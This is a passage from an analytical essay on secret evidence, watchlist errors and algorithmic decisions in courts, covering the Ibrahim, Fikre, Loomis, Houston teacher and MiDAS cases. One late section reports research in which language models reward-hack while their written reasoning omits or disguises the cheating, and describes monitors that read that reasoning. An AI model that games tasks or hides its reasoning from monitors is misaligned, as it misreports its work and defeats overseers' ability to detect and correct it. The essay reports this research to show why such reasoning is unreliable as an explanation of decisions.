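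The European Court of Human Rights held by ten votes to seven that these powers made up for what he had missed. It would have preferred the Czech courts to give him at least a summary of the accusations and of the checks they had carried out. It admitted that it could not judge how thorough those checks had been, since the Czech judges could hardly describe them without revealing secrets. The majority's reasoning is awkward because it treated the judges' scrutiny as the main safeguard while accepting that nobody outside could tell how well it had worked. Strasbourg Observers (2017) criticised the ruling for treating the courts' full access to the evidence as sufficient in itself.

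Five of the dissenting judges accepted that some documents had to stay secret, but they did not accept that the man could be told nothing. They doubted that telling an official he was suspected of corruption would expose anyone's methods, and pointed out that losing his clearance would already have put him on his guard. They wrote that without his answer, a court has to find the flaws in the case against him and build the defence itself, and so becomes his advocate. They were more troubled that the secret services supply the file and control almost everything in it. The man was later prosecuted for organised crime and corruption offences, and the dissenters thought he must have guessed why he had lost his clearance. But they asked what would have happened to someone whose file was wrong or fabricated.

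Their view has since gained support. In *Case of Muhammad and Muhammad v. Romania*, the same court required Romania to tell two students more about why it was expelling them. Three judges, Yudkivska, Motoc and Paczolay (2020), complained that the majority had departed from *Regner* and moved towards the dissenters' view in that case.

### Finding facts without deciding the risk

Britain's Special Immigration Appeals Commission looks much better equipped than an American appeals court because it has special advocates, can hear new evidence and can make its own findings of fact. The UK Supreme Court decided how far those powers extend in *U3 (AP) (Appellant) v Secretary of State for the Home Department (Respondent)* (2025).

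U3, a mother of three, lived in territory held by the Islamic State in Syria from 2014 to 2017. The Home Secretary took away her British citizenship in 2017 and later refused to let her return to join her children, whom Britain had brought back in 2019. She said she was not a threat. The commission dismissed her appeals, and the Supreme Court unanimously agreed with the result.

The Supreme Court held that the commission can decide whether an event probably happened, but must not replace the Home Secretary's assessment of risk with its own. The commission asks whether the evidence as a whole gives that assessment a rational basis. The Supreme Court rejected the Court of Appeal's view that the underlying facts must be more likely than not. A risk is a possibility, so several uncertain pieces of intelligence can together justify concern even if none would do so alone. The Home Secretary's decision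 would not be irrational merely because the chance that U3 had been in Syria was below 50 per cent.

This reasoning makes sense for assessing risk, since someone with a one-in-three chance of having trained with a terrorist group may well be worth worrying about. But it leaves the person in a weak position, because they may lose even if they persuade the commission that an allegation is probably false. Adding pieces of intelligence together also overstates the risk if several of them repeat the same rumour.

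The approach may spread beyond terrorism cases. A later UK Supreme Court appeal, *C9 (Appellant) v Secretary of State for the Home Department (Respondent)*, concerns whether the commission needs a separate approach when ministers remove citizenship because of serious organised crime.

### When secrecy removes the evidence altogether

In Khalid's case the government wanted the judges to read its secret evidence and rely on it, but in other American lawsuits it argues that judges must not use such evidence at all. The state secrets privilege lets the government keep information out of a case if disclosure would harm national security. Sometimes the case goes on without that information. But if the government would need the information to defend itself, or if continuing would risk exposing it, a judge may have to dismiss the claim without deciding whether the plaintiff was right.

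Yassir Fazaga and two other Muslims in southern California sued the FBI in 2011. They relied on a sworn statement by Craig Monteilh, a paid informant in 2006 and 2007, that his handlers had told him to gather information on Muslims in general. The FBI replied that it needed specific grounds to investigate anyone and that the operation had concerned fewer than 25 people. It would not reveal whom it had investigated or why. A district judge read classified declarations explaining the need for secrecy, accepted the privilege and dismissed the claims of religious discrimination.

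In December 2024 the Ninth Circuit revived some of the claims. According to Bloomberg Government's *US High Court Tosses Ninth Circuit Ruling in State-Secrets Case* (2026), it held that the government had not shown that losing the secret information would deprive it of a valid defence, or that continuing the case posed an unacceptable risk of disclosure. A judge would have to read the material privately and decide whether it defeated the claim. In their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, the government's lawyers, Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, objected that privileged evidence is supposed to be removed from the case, not used to decide it. They cited a 1953 Supreme Court ruling that judges should not endanger a secret by insisting on seeing it, even alone in chambers.

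In 2025, Monteilh said that his sworn declarations were false and that the FBI had followed specific evidence. According to the government, he now says he organised the lawsuit in revenge for his arrest and imprisonment. *Federal Bureau of Investigation, et al. v. Yassir Fazaga, et al* (2026), a one-paragraph order the U.S. Supreme Court issued on 6 April, vacated the Ninth Circuit's ruling and sent the case back for the district court to reconsider in light of these developments. The order did not decide whether judges may use privileged evidence to test a defence.

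The FBI's records of whom it investigated, and why, would be far better evidence than either of Monteilh's accounts. If the discrimination claim is false, the records could have helped to show that years ago. Excluding them protects the secret but leaves a court to work out when one unreliable witness was telling the truth. The Ninth Circuit's method would have used the records, though the plaintiffs would still have had no chance to answer them. Khalid could face the same difficulty if he sues the Center in a district court, where the government could claim the privilege over his file.

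### How much judges should defer

One argument for deferring to officials is that those who run informants or read intelligence every day may see a pattern that a judge would miss. In *U3*, the UK Supreme Court added a constitutional argument, that Parliament gave the decision to a minister who takes expert advice and answers to Parliament for the result.

The other argument is that the two possible mistakes do unequal harm. A wrongly listed traveller can't fly, but if a judge wrongly clears a hijacker, many people may die. If *p* is the chance that someone will carry out an attack that a ban would prevent, *H* the harm from the attack and *c* the harm the ban does to that person, a ban is worthwhile whenever *p* > *c*/*H*. If the attack would be ten thousand times as harmful as the ban, officials should ban anyone with more than a one-in-ten-thousand chance of carrying it out, even though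 nearly everyone banned near that threshold would be harmless.

This is a good reason to let elected governments decide how much risk is tolerable, but a much weaker reason for judges to defer on the facts that determine *p*. Judges routinely decide questions like whether a man went to a particular meeting or whether his mother has a grudge against him. The argument also has no obvious limit, since a large enough *H* would justify keeping anyone on the list on almost any evidence. And officials already have a strong incentive to be cautious, because they will take the blame if they clear an attacker but face very little criticism if they ground an innocent man.

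Judges' lack of expertise also makes a one-sided hearing more dangerous, because a judge who does not know how intelligence reports go wrong especially needs someone to point out the flaws. Without that person, the judge asks only whether the government's conclusion is reasonable given a file that the government assembled to support it. A file that has already passed through several agencies will seldom fail that test.

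Such review probably does some good before a case reaches court, since officials who know a judge may read the file have a reason to leave out the worst nominations. But it does little for a person whose file is plausible but wrong. Judges could improve the review without disclosing anything more. They could defer to the government on how much danger is acceptable, decide disputed facts themselves, and give less weight to accusations the person never had a chance to answer, as the Court of Justice suggested in *Kadi II*. They could also insist on seeing the Center's whole file, including any evidence in the person's favor.

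## How often have these procedures found and undone mistakes?

Rahinah Ibrahim needed more than seven years of litigation to find out that an FBI agent's mistake on a form had put her on the No Fly List. Hers is probably the best-documented watchlist error, because she got a full trial, which almost nobody else has had.

### A form filled in backwards

In November 2004 Ibrahim was a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University. According to the Ninth Circuit's ruling in *Ibrahim v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2019), Agent Kevin Kelley wanted to put her on four lists, including the Selectee List, but not on the No Fly List. The form named six lists and told agents to tick the ones a person should *not* be on. Kelley ticked the four he wanted, which nominated her to the other two, the No Fly List and a border-inspection list.

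On 2 January 2005 Ibrahim went to San Francisco airport to fly to a conference in Hawaii. She was recovering from surgery and needed a wheelchair. Airline staff found her name on the No Fly List and called the police, who handcuffed her and held her for about two hours. Around the same time, the Center decided she did not belong on the list and removed her. Officials therefore corrected the worst part of the error almost immediately. But they did not explain the error to Ibrahim, and Kelley did not know he had made it until her lawyers questioned him under oath in September 2013.

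Her other records kept changing:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 2005 | Off the No Fly List, but still on the watchlist and the Selectee List |
| December 2005 | Off the Selectee List; added to the lists shared with Canada and Australia |
| September 2006 | Off the watchlist, because officials had no reasonable suspicion |
| March 2007 | Back on the watchlist |
| May 2007 | Off again |
| October 2009 | Back on, under a secret exception to the reasonable-suspicion standard |

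The government gave no reason at trial for adding her to the foreign lists in 2005 or for relisting her in 2007.

The State Department also revoked Ibrahim's student visa on 31 January 2005. Four weeks earlier, an official there had complained that a stack of planned revocations, including hers, contained almost no derogatory information. To learn why the FBI was investigating these people, the official would have had to telephone each agent, and had no time for that. The department therefore treated the existence of an investigation as reason enough to revoke a visa. A colleague guessed that Ibrahim would probably qualify for a new visa, but explained that the idea was to revoke first and resolve the issues later. Ibrahim has not been allowed back into the United States since.

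### What it took to expose the mistake

Ibrahim complained to TSA in March 2005. Nearly a year later she got a letter saying that officials had corrected any records that needed it, but not whether hers did. By then she had sued. The district court twice dismissed her claims against the federal government, and an appeals court twice revived at least some of them. Her lawyers then questioned witnesses, and more than two hundred times government lawyers objected or told the witness not to answer.

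In 2013 Judge William Alsup, who was hearing Rahinah Ibrahim's lawsuit over the No Fly List, reviewed the disputed documents one by one, mostly in private. He let the government withhold nearly all the classified ones but ordered it to hand over most of the rest, including her watchlist history, and to produce witnesses. In May the government admitted that it had put her on the list inadvertently, but it gave no details. Her lawyers got those four months later from Kelley, the FBI agent who had made the mistake. Alsup's private review helped Ibrahim mainly because it got unclassified evidence to her lawyers, who knew what to ask.

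Ibrahim missed the five-day trial in December 2013 because the government had refused her a visa. Her daughter, a US citizen due to testify, could not board her flight from Kuala Lumpur because officials had matched her to a watchlist category meant for deciding whether foreigners may enter the country. They corrected the record a day later. Neither side used classified information at the trial, although the government had argued that state secrets required Alsup to dismiss the case. He later wrote that revealing Kelley's error had not betrayed "any worthwhile methods or sources".

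### Correcting every copy

On 14 January 2014 Alsup ruled that the government had denied Ibrahim due process. Telling her that she was off the No Fly List was the easy part of the remedy. The harder part was that deleting an entry from the central database does not delete the copies other agencies already hold. He compared this to "a bad credit report that will never go away". He therefore ordered the government to:

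1. search all its terrorist watchlists and related records for entries about her;
2. remove every reference to Kelley's 2004 designations, or add a correction in the same paragraph saying that nobody should rely on them;
3. file declarations under oath, describing the steps officials had taken for each list.

The government said it had already fixed the mistake, and Alsup replied that in that case checking again would do no harm. His order is a good model for correcting errors in linked databases. It has the people who can see the databases trace copies of the error, which Ibrahim could not have done herself because she did not know which databases held her name. An official who swears that a list is free of the error also has a personal reason to check.

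However, deleting a false entry does not reverse decisions that other officials have already made, and an American court cannot order Canada or Australia to correct its files. Alsup also let the visa refusals stand. He had read classified information, unrelated to Kelley's form, that justified them if accurate, but Ibrahim had no chance to answer it. The government conceded that she had never been a threat to national security, yet it kept her on the watchlist under the secret exception. Alsup noted that some legal grounds for refusing a visa do not require the applicant to be dangerous. One covers the spouses and children of people who are barred.

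The trial also did not establish why the FBI had wanted her on any list. Kelley had interviewed her in December 2004 and asked about Jemaah Islamiyah, a terrorist organisation. She belonged to Jemaah Islah Malaysia, a professional association with a similar name. Alsup did not find that Kelley had confused the two, and the Ninth Circuit wrote in 2019 that it still did not know how she first came to officials' attention.

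Ibrahim's case was comparatively easy because the government admitted both that it had made a mistake and that she was harmless. An expert witness for Ibrahim, writing in Just Security, warned that courts would face harder questions when the error was less blatant. If Kelley had filled in the form correctly, Ibrahim would have faced a suspicion she could not see, with no clerical error to find.

### The bill

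Ibrahim's law firm, McManis Faulkner, represented her without charge, hoping to recover its fees under a statute that makes the federal government pay a winning opponent's legal costs unless the government's position was "substantially justified". The firm asked for about $3.63 million in fees and $294,000 in expenses. In October 2014 Alsup awarded about $420,000 and $35,000, less than 12 per cent of the total. He considered separately whether the government's position was justified at each stage of the case, and refused fees for some of the claims he had not needed to decide.

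In January 2019 the Ninth Circuit told the judge to recalculate the legal fees. It said he should have judged the government's position as a whole, including the original mistake, and should not have counted claims he didn't need to decide as losses. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case that October. Papers, Please!'s *Lawyers who challenged “no-fly” order finally get paid* (2020) reports that the government paid an undisclosed amount to settle in December 2020, almost fifteen years after Ibrahim sued.

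Papers, Please!, which campaigns for the right to travel, believes the government wanted to show that fighting a No Fly order was futile and ruinously expensive. The court records do not establish that motive, but the case could discourage other lawyers whether or not the government intended it to. Few firms can wait that long for payment, and this firm would probably have recovered nothing if Kelley had ticked the correct boxes.

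### Removal without a reason

People who come off the list usually learn much less than Ibrahim did. The government told seven of the *Latif* plaintiffs only that they were not currently on the list. Yonas Fikre, a US citizen, got a similar notice three years after he sued.

Fikre travelled from his home in Portland, Oregon, to Sudan on business in 2009. He says that two FBI agents met him at the US embassy, told him he was on the No Fly List, and offered to help get him off it if he would inform on members of his mosque. He refused. He then went to the United Arab Emirates, where he says the authorities imprisoned him for 106 days at the FBI's request and tortured him. He sued in 2013 while living in Sweden. In early 2015 officials reconsidered his listing under their new procedure and kept him on the list. Fourteen months later they took him off and asked the court to dismiss his lawsuit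 as moot, meaning nothing was left to decide.

An official swore that Fikre would not go back on the No Fly List "based on the currently available information". The district court dismissed the case twice and the Ninth Circuit revived it twice. On 19 March 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously agreed with the Ninth Circuit. *FBI v. Fikre* (2024) holds that a defendant who stops doing something after being sued must show that the conduct cannot reasonably be expected to resume. *Supreme Court rules No Fly List dispute can go forward* (Howe, 2024) explains that defendants could otherwise stop, wait for the case to end, and start again. The official's promise covered what Fikre had already done, but it did not rule out relisting him if he did something similar in future.

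Fikre's lawyers at Jenner & Block said the ruling meant that the government could not avoid review by "selectively mooting out cases", but it may still be able to do so by making a stronger promise not to relist someone. Justice Alito, joined by Justice Kavanaugh, wrote separately that officials need not disclose classified information to show that a case is moot. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Fikre v. Federal Bureau of Investigation* records that in June 2025 a judge let Fikre's claims about his own treatment proceed but rejected his challenge to the list as a whole. By then, twelve years after he sued, no court had decided whether officials had good grounds to list him.

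An airline refused to let Saadiq Long, the Air Force veteran, fly from Qatar to visit his sick mother in 2012, and he sued in 2015. Officials eventually told him they were concerned about training he had taken part in and about his November 2015 arrest in Gaziantep, a Turkish city near Syria. The arrest came three years after the refused flight, so it cannot explain why officials first listed him. Long replied in writing, but TSA decided in April 2019 to keep him on the list. The Center removed him in 2020, while he was still in court, and gave the same promise as in Fikre's case. An appeals court accepted the promise in 2022 and declared his No Fly claims moot.

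In *Long v. Bondi* (2025), the Fourth Circuit reversed its earlier position because of *Fikre*. It also let Long challenge his place on the wider watchlist. Coming off the No Fly List had let him board a plane, but other agencies could still use the rest of his watchlist record. Long, now a truck driver in Oklahoma, had applied for permits to enter secure transport facilities and to carry hazardous materials. TSA, which can search the watchlist when it considers such applications, provisionally refused both in May 2025. Long also said that Oklahoma City police had stopped him five times between November 2022 and January 2023 because officers could see his watchlist status in an FBI database. The police department agreed to no longer stop anyone solely because of that status.

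Removal can still end a case if the traveller has challenged only TSA's final order. Fahmi Moharam, a dual US and Yemeni citizen, asked the federal appeals court in Washington to review such an order, but the Center took him off the list before the court ruled. The judges dismissed his case as moot, according to Bloomberg Law's *No Fly List Removal of Yemeni American Moots D.C. Circuit Appeal* (2025). The Fourth Circuit distinguished Moharam's case from Long's because Moharam had not asked for an injunction or challenged the Center's original grounds for listing him. Delisting can therefore end a case more easily when the traveller follows the government's procedure, going through DHS TRIP and then to an appeals court, than when the traveller sues the Center directly.

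These removals are hard to interpret. Officials may have discovered that they were wrong from the start, or the information may have been good once and become stale. Officials may also have remained suspicious but not wanted a judge to examine the evidence. An innocent person would prefer the record to show that the listing was a mistake, but the government gives the same notice in every case.

Tarhuni's account of his trip to Libya helped to get him off the list. The letter Long received was in some ways more specific than Tarhuni's, since it named a city and a month, but his reply failed. Reasons a person can respond to give them a chance to change the result, but officials still have to believe the response. Two cases are too few to estimate how often officials do.

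### What the numbers count

Official figures cover many more people, but most of these figures count complaints or records rather than proven mistakes. The older ones below come from government audits that Alsup quoted in his ruling, and the most recent from GAO.

| Period | What officials or auditors counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| December 2003 to January 2006 | Tens of thousands of possible matches sent to the Center | About half were the wrong person |
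| January 2005 to February 2007 | 388 closed redress inquiries | 13% were the wrong person; 20% led to removal from the watchlist |
| July 2006 to January 2007 | 71,872 No Fly records | The government decided to cut the list to 34,230 |
| 2007 | 105 watchlist records checked in a Justice Department audit | 38% had errors or inconsistencies that the Center's own checks had missed |
| December 2021 to September 2023 | About 20,000 complaints to DHS TRIP from US persons | 88 ended in removal; about 180 people stayed on the list |

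The removal rate depends heavily on whether it is measured against all complaints or only those from people on the list. In the latest period, removals were 0.4 per cent of all complaints, but the great majority of people who complain are not on the list, so this low rate does not show that the list is rarely wrong. The D.C. Circuit (2025) cited a government figure that about 98 per cent of inquiries have no connection with anyone on the watchlist. If the 88 people removed and the roughly 180 who stayed on were the only complainants listed, then about a third of listed complainants were removed.

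A one-in-three removal rate still does not show how many listings were mistaken, because the rate also depends on how often reviewers catch mistakes and how often they remove people who belong on the list. The rate would be one in three if a third of the listed complainants were there by mistake and reviewers removed exactly those people. It would also be one in three if two-thirds were there by mistake and reviewers removed only half of those people, or if every listing was correct and officials dropped a third of them for other reasons.

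There is some evidence that these procedures miss a substantial share of mistakes. Judge Alsup found that the Terrorist Screening Center's redress staff relied on existing records, did no new fieldwork, and did not always ask the nominating agency for more information. They would probably miss a false but convincing report, as would judges reading a sealed file.

Failed appeals are just as hard to interpret. U3 lost before Britain's immigration commission and Khalid lost in an American appeals court, both under standards of review that were lenient towards officials. A high failure rate in such cases could mean that officials choose their targets carefully, or that courts rarely overrule them.

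An independent reviewer who gathers new information should do better than one who only rereads the file. Since 2010, the UN list that included Kadi has had an Ombudsperson, who questions governments, normally meets the person asking to be removed, and makes a recommendation. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove someone takes effect unless the responsible committee unanimously rejects it or a member refers the matter to the Security Council. Most completed petitions have succeeded, including Kadi's in October 2012, nine months before he won *Kadi II*. But the Ombudsperson considers whether the listing has a credible basis today, so someone who broke with al-Qaeda ten years ago can succeed even if the original listing was right. People with a strong case for removal are also more likely to apply, so the success rate among petitioners may be well above the error rate on the list.

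Audits avoid this last problem because auditors can choose records that nobody has complained about. If the 105 records in the 2007 audit were a random sample, the true share of records with errors was probably between 29 and 47 per cent. Not all of those errors would have been serious, since a wrong birth date counts as an error whether or not the person belongs on the list. But a wrong birth date can still matter a good deal to an innocent traveller who was born on that date.

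Complaint figures also leave out people who never learn they are listed, or who suspect it but do not complain. The 388 inquiries closed by February 2007 led to about 78 removals from the watchlist. The Center's own review of the No Fly List, which did not depend on people knowing they were listed, identified 37,642 records for removal from that list over about six months. Some of those people may have been moved to a less restrictive list, and some records may have been selected because of a policy change rather than a mistake.

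## What changes when the conclusion comes from an algorithm?

Rahinah Ibrahim's lawyers learned that she had been barred from flying by mistake when they questioned the FBI agent who made the error. Nobody can question an algorithm under oath, and people assessed by software may know the result, and even see the data, without being able to tell whether the result is right. American courts have faced this problem in disputes about teachers, sentencing and unemployment benefits, where information was kept secret for commercial reasons or for no good reason.

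### Scores that nobody could recompute

From 2011 to 2015 the Houston school district rated teachers partly on a score from a private company, SAS. Its software compared the progress of a teacher's students in standardised tests with the statewide average, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. A teacher who scored below −2 was rated "well below" average. An expert for the teachers saw no meaningful difference between −1.99 and −2.01, but the two scores fell into different categories.

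In 2012 the Houston Independent School District set a goal of keeping no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective, and it assessed principals partly on progress towards that goal. The teachers' union and several teachers sued. Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith described the rating system in the federal court's *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*. SAS, the company that calculated the teachers' scores, kept its code and method secret from both the teachers and the district, and the district never checked the scores. The teachers' expert saw far more of the code than any teacher could, but still could not reproduce the scores.

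Finding a mistake would not have helped much either. The district told teachers that correcting one score meant paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which could change everyone else's score. Smith observed that each score depended on all the others, so a teacher could not verify her own without the data behind everyone's. In Houston, that data included the test records of thousands of children, whereas Saad bin Khalid's sealed file was presumably about him and the people around him.

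Smith relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after urine tests showed traces of cocaine. The samples no longer existed, and an appeals court held that hearing about the laboratory's methods, and even cross-examining its director, did not make up for losing the chance to test the samples independently. The school district objected that the Constitution did not entitle teachers to put SAS out of business by exposing its trade secrets. Smith agreed, and wrote that the proper remedy was "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact".

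British ministers faced a very similar choice after *AF*, between disclosing enough and giving up the measure. American judges have refused to impose that choice on a government with classified intelligence, but Smith readily imposed it on a school district using licensed software.

He had decided only that the claim could go to trial, and the district settled in October 2017 before it did. According to a union press release reproduced in Ravitch's *Good News VAM Is Dead in Houston* (2017), the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not independently test or challenge.

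The teachers lost their other argument, that the scores were a bad measure of teaching. One of their experts had conceded that the scores correlated with a teacher's effect on test results, and Smith held that the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". His reasoning would protect a teacher whose score SAS had miscalculated, but not a good teacher whose low score SAS had calculated correctly. The *Kashem* plaintiffs had a similar problem when they tried to get a ruling on whether anyone can predict terrorism.

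### Seeing the answers but not the formula

A year earlier, Wisconsin's highest court had accepted much less. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing from a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors said he had driven it in a drive-by shooting, which he denied, according to the ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances*. The judge who sentenced him to six years in prison cited a report from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending and had rated him high risk. The company that sold COMPAS would not reveal how it calculated the scores.

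In *State v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court unanimously held that this did not violate due process. Loomis had seen the report, including the questions and answers behind the scores, and could point out any that were wrong. Much of the remaining data came from public records of his own criminal history. The justices also said that a judge must not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give other reasons that would support the sentence without it. Future reports had to carry warnings that:

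- the company kept its method secret;
- the scores described groups and not individuals;
- Wisconsin had not validated the tool on its own population;
- some studies had questioned whether it overstated the risk from minority offenders;
- its designers had not intended it for sentencing.

Access to the inputs is valuable because many database errors come from wrong data, and it would have helped Ibrahim. But suppose a report lists three previous arrests when the defendant has had only two. He can get that corrected, but he can't tell whether the correction would move him from high risk to medium unless someone recalculates the score. He also can't object that the formula counts the same event twice, once as an arrest and again as a conviction, because he doesn't know whether it does.

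The warnings are less useful than they look, because a judge who reads that a tool may exaggerate the risk from some groups does not learn whether it exaggerated the risk from this man, or by how much. The judge could ignore the score, discount it by some arbitrary amount or rely on it as before. The requirement to give independent reasons is also easy to satisfy, since a judge who has already seen "high risk" can usually find other reasons to cite about a convicted offender.

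The different outcomes depend partly on how much the score counted. Smith noted that in Wisconsin the score was supposed to be one factor among several. Houston made the same claim about its own scores, arguing that a hearing officer was free to disregard them. Smith wrote that this argument "beggars belief", given the district's official policy of getting rid of teachers with low scores.

### Forty thousand accusations without facts

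From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS both to look for discrepancies in the records of people who had claimed benefits and to decide whether they had committed fraud. The system was unsophisticated. According to the appeals court's second ruling, in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.*, it ran on logic trees, which are chains of fixed rules.

One rule spread a worker's earnings evenly over a quarter of the year. If a carpenter earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, lost the job, and truthfully reported no income for the next eight weeks, the software would assign $500 to every week and treat all eight reports as lies.

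*Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (Clay, 2019) describes what happened next, based on the lawsuit's allegations, which the court had to accept as true at that stage. MiDAS sent a questionnaire asking whether the person had intentionally given false information and why they had believed they were entitled to benefits. One of the suggested answers was "I needed the money". The form did not say what the agency suspected. It went to online accounts that many people no longer checked, and anyone who did not reply within ten days was found by default to have committed fraud. The penalty was four times the benefits, often between $10,000 and $50,000. Patti Cahoo learned of the 2014 fraud finding against her only when the agency rejected a new claim in December 2015. Her landlord later evicted her for not paying the rent.

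A single letter giving the gist of the allegation would have resolved many of these cases. If the agency had told the carpenter it believed he earned $500 in a particular week, he could have sent back his payslips. Unlike the watchlist, the system did not rely on informants whose identities needed protecting.

The state eventually rechecked the findings. An early review of some of them found that 93 per cent were wrong, as reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The full review covered the cases of 49,910 people, according to the State of Michigan's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Among findings that nobody had appealed, the agency reversed 85 per cent of the 40,195 that the computer had made alone and 44 per cent of the 22,589 that began with the computer and then went to an investigator, or about 44,000 in total. In a May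 2017 progress report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the state blamed averaged wages for 72 per cent of the reversals so far.

In its final review, the agency said that most of the people it cleared had received money they weren't entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud, so these figures don't mean that the software was wrong about everything. Payroll records can show that someone was overpaid, but the penalty depended on the person having lied on purpose, which those records cannot show.

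The federal lawsuit achieved little. In 2019 an appeals court let the due process claim proceed, but in 2023 it granted immunity to the last two officials in the case. Evidence had shown that each of the four remaining plaintiffs got notices naming the employer and the period in question, and could have appealed, months or years before the state took any money. The judges said that no earlier case clearly made what the officials did unlawful, and they did not decide whether it was.

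A case in the state courts was more successful. Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022) reports that the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that people could seek damages for violations of the state constitution. The state settled for $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* (2024) reports that about 3,200 people would share it, which works out at roughly $6,250 each before legal fees. Many others got nothing from the settlement because an earlier ruling had excluded anyone from whom the state first collected money before 9 March 2015 (State of Michigan, 2022), though the agency separately promised more than $20.8 million in refunds.

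### Criteria that change by themselves

MiDAS at least applied the same rules every day. A machine-learning system derives its rules from data, and some systems keep adjusting them while in use. The EU's highest court considered this possibility in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), in which a Belgian human rights group challenged the rules on airline passenger data. EU law requires airlines to hand over booking records, including itineraries, payment details and contact information. Special police units compare these records with databases and with "pre-determined" criteria meant to pick out unknown people who might be involved in terrorism or serious crime.

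The Court of Justice held that the word "pre-determined" rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria, or their weights, without human intervention and review. It was mainly concerned that if nobody can tell why a program flagged a passenger, an official can't properly review the match and the passenger can't show that the program discriminated.

Changing the criteria also destroys evidence. Suppose a system flags a woman on Monday, updates itself overnight, and would no longer flag her by the time she gets to court. The version that flagged her is gone, like the controllers' urine samples. An agency could avoid this by saving every version, but that would not address the court's other concern, because a preserved model can still be incomprehensible. The court's wording arguably permits a model that engineers train, test and freeze before use, although it may be just as hard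 to understand.

The court also ruled that officials need not show passengers the criteria when they first act on a match, but must enable them to understand how the criteria and programs work, so that they can decide whether to sue. If they sue, the judge must be able to examine the criteria, the program and the evidence. The passenger must be able to examine them too, except where state security is at stake. A traveller in Khalid's position would probably fall within that exception and get an explanation of how the criteria and programs work, but not the evidence.

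### Why a gist is harder to write

The rule in *AF*, that a suspect must learn the essence of the allegations, works only if the allegations have an essence. They usually do when they come from a human analyst, whose suspicion began with something like a meeting or a payment that officials can describe without naming the informant.

A model may have no such fact to describe. Take a simple one that multiplies each input *x*ᵢ by a weight *w*ᵢ and adds up the results:

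*S* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

Suppose a model flags anyone who scores above 100, and a traveller scores 110 from 2,000 inputs. The largest input adds 2 points, and the top five together add 8. If he proves that all five are wrong and the model drops them, he still scores 102. No single fact put him above 100. In more complicated models, the effect of one input depends on the others, so officials can't say how many points any one input added.

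An official who has to write the gist has several options, none of them very good:

| What the official could write | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| All 2,000 inputs | The traveller can check them but can't tell which ones to argue about, and some may expose a source |
| The five inputs that added most | He can refute all five and still be flagged |
| "Your travel and payment patterns" | Too vague to answer |
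| A model's own account of its reasons | It may not describe what produced the result |

Inputs can also be hard to contest even when they are few and accurate. If an analyst thinks a man's trip was for terrorist training, the man can reply that he was visiting his sick father. But if a model raised his score because he paid cash for a one-way ticket, and people who do that have more often turned out to be dangerous, he can't deny the purchase. He can only argue that the pattern is a bad reason to suspect *him*, and to do that he needs to know the pattern.

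### Reasons that may not be the real ones

Current language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but researchers have found that this reasoning is often not faithful, meaning that it doesn't report what actually produced the answer. That weakens the last option in the table, which is tempting because the written reasoning reads like a ready-made statement of reasons.

Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. They added hints to exam questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When a hint changed the model's answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 about 39 per cent. Those models are old now, but the same test can be run on newer ones. If the hint had been an applicant's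 nationality, most of the written explanations would have left it out.

Training can make this worse. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small experimental run in which training against cheating on tasks also put pressure on the model's written reasoning. According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words about cheating became 61 per cent less common, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of cheating that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, talk of cheating stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure caused the drop in mentions of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this run as an example of why Google does not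 penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

The UK AI Security Institute found something similar using a different method. Its researchers trained open models with a common penalty that keeps a model close to its original version, and the models learned to cheat while their reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, 2026).

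All of these experiments used exam questions or artificial tasks, and none tested a system that judges travellers or benefit claimants. But the Google result suggests that if an agency penalises explanations that mention religion, the model may keep using religion without mentioning it, and the agency would probably think it had fixed the problem.

A model's written reasoning is still worth keeping. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) reports that a simple monitor, built from an older model, read another model's reasoning and was very effective at catching it cheating. For someone contesting a decision, reasoning that mentions an improper factor is strong evidence that something went wrong, though the lack of any such mention is only weak evidence that everything was fine.

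### When a person signs off

Agencies often reply that a human makes the final decision. Experiments give some reason to doubt how much this helps. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had students monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit and gave some of the students a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report a problem, students with the aid noticed it 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. When the aid recommended something wrong, the students using it mostly followed the recommendation, even though the other instruments showed that it was wrong.

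Wrong AI suggestions mislead experts less, but experts' accuracy can still fall sharply. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, showed 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced group rated 82 per cent of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. The least experienced group's accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent.

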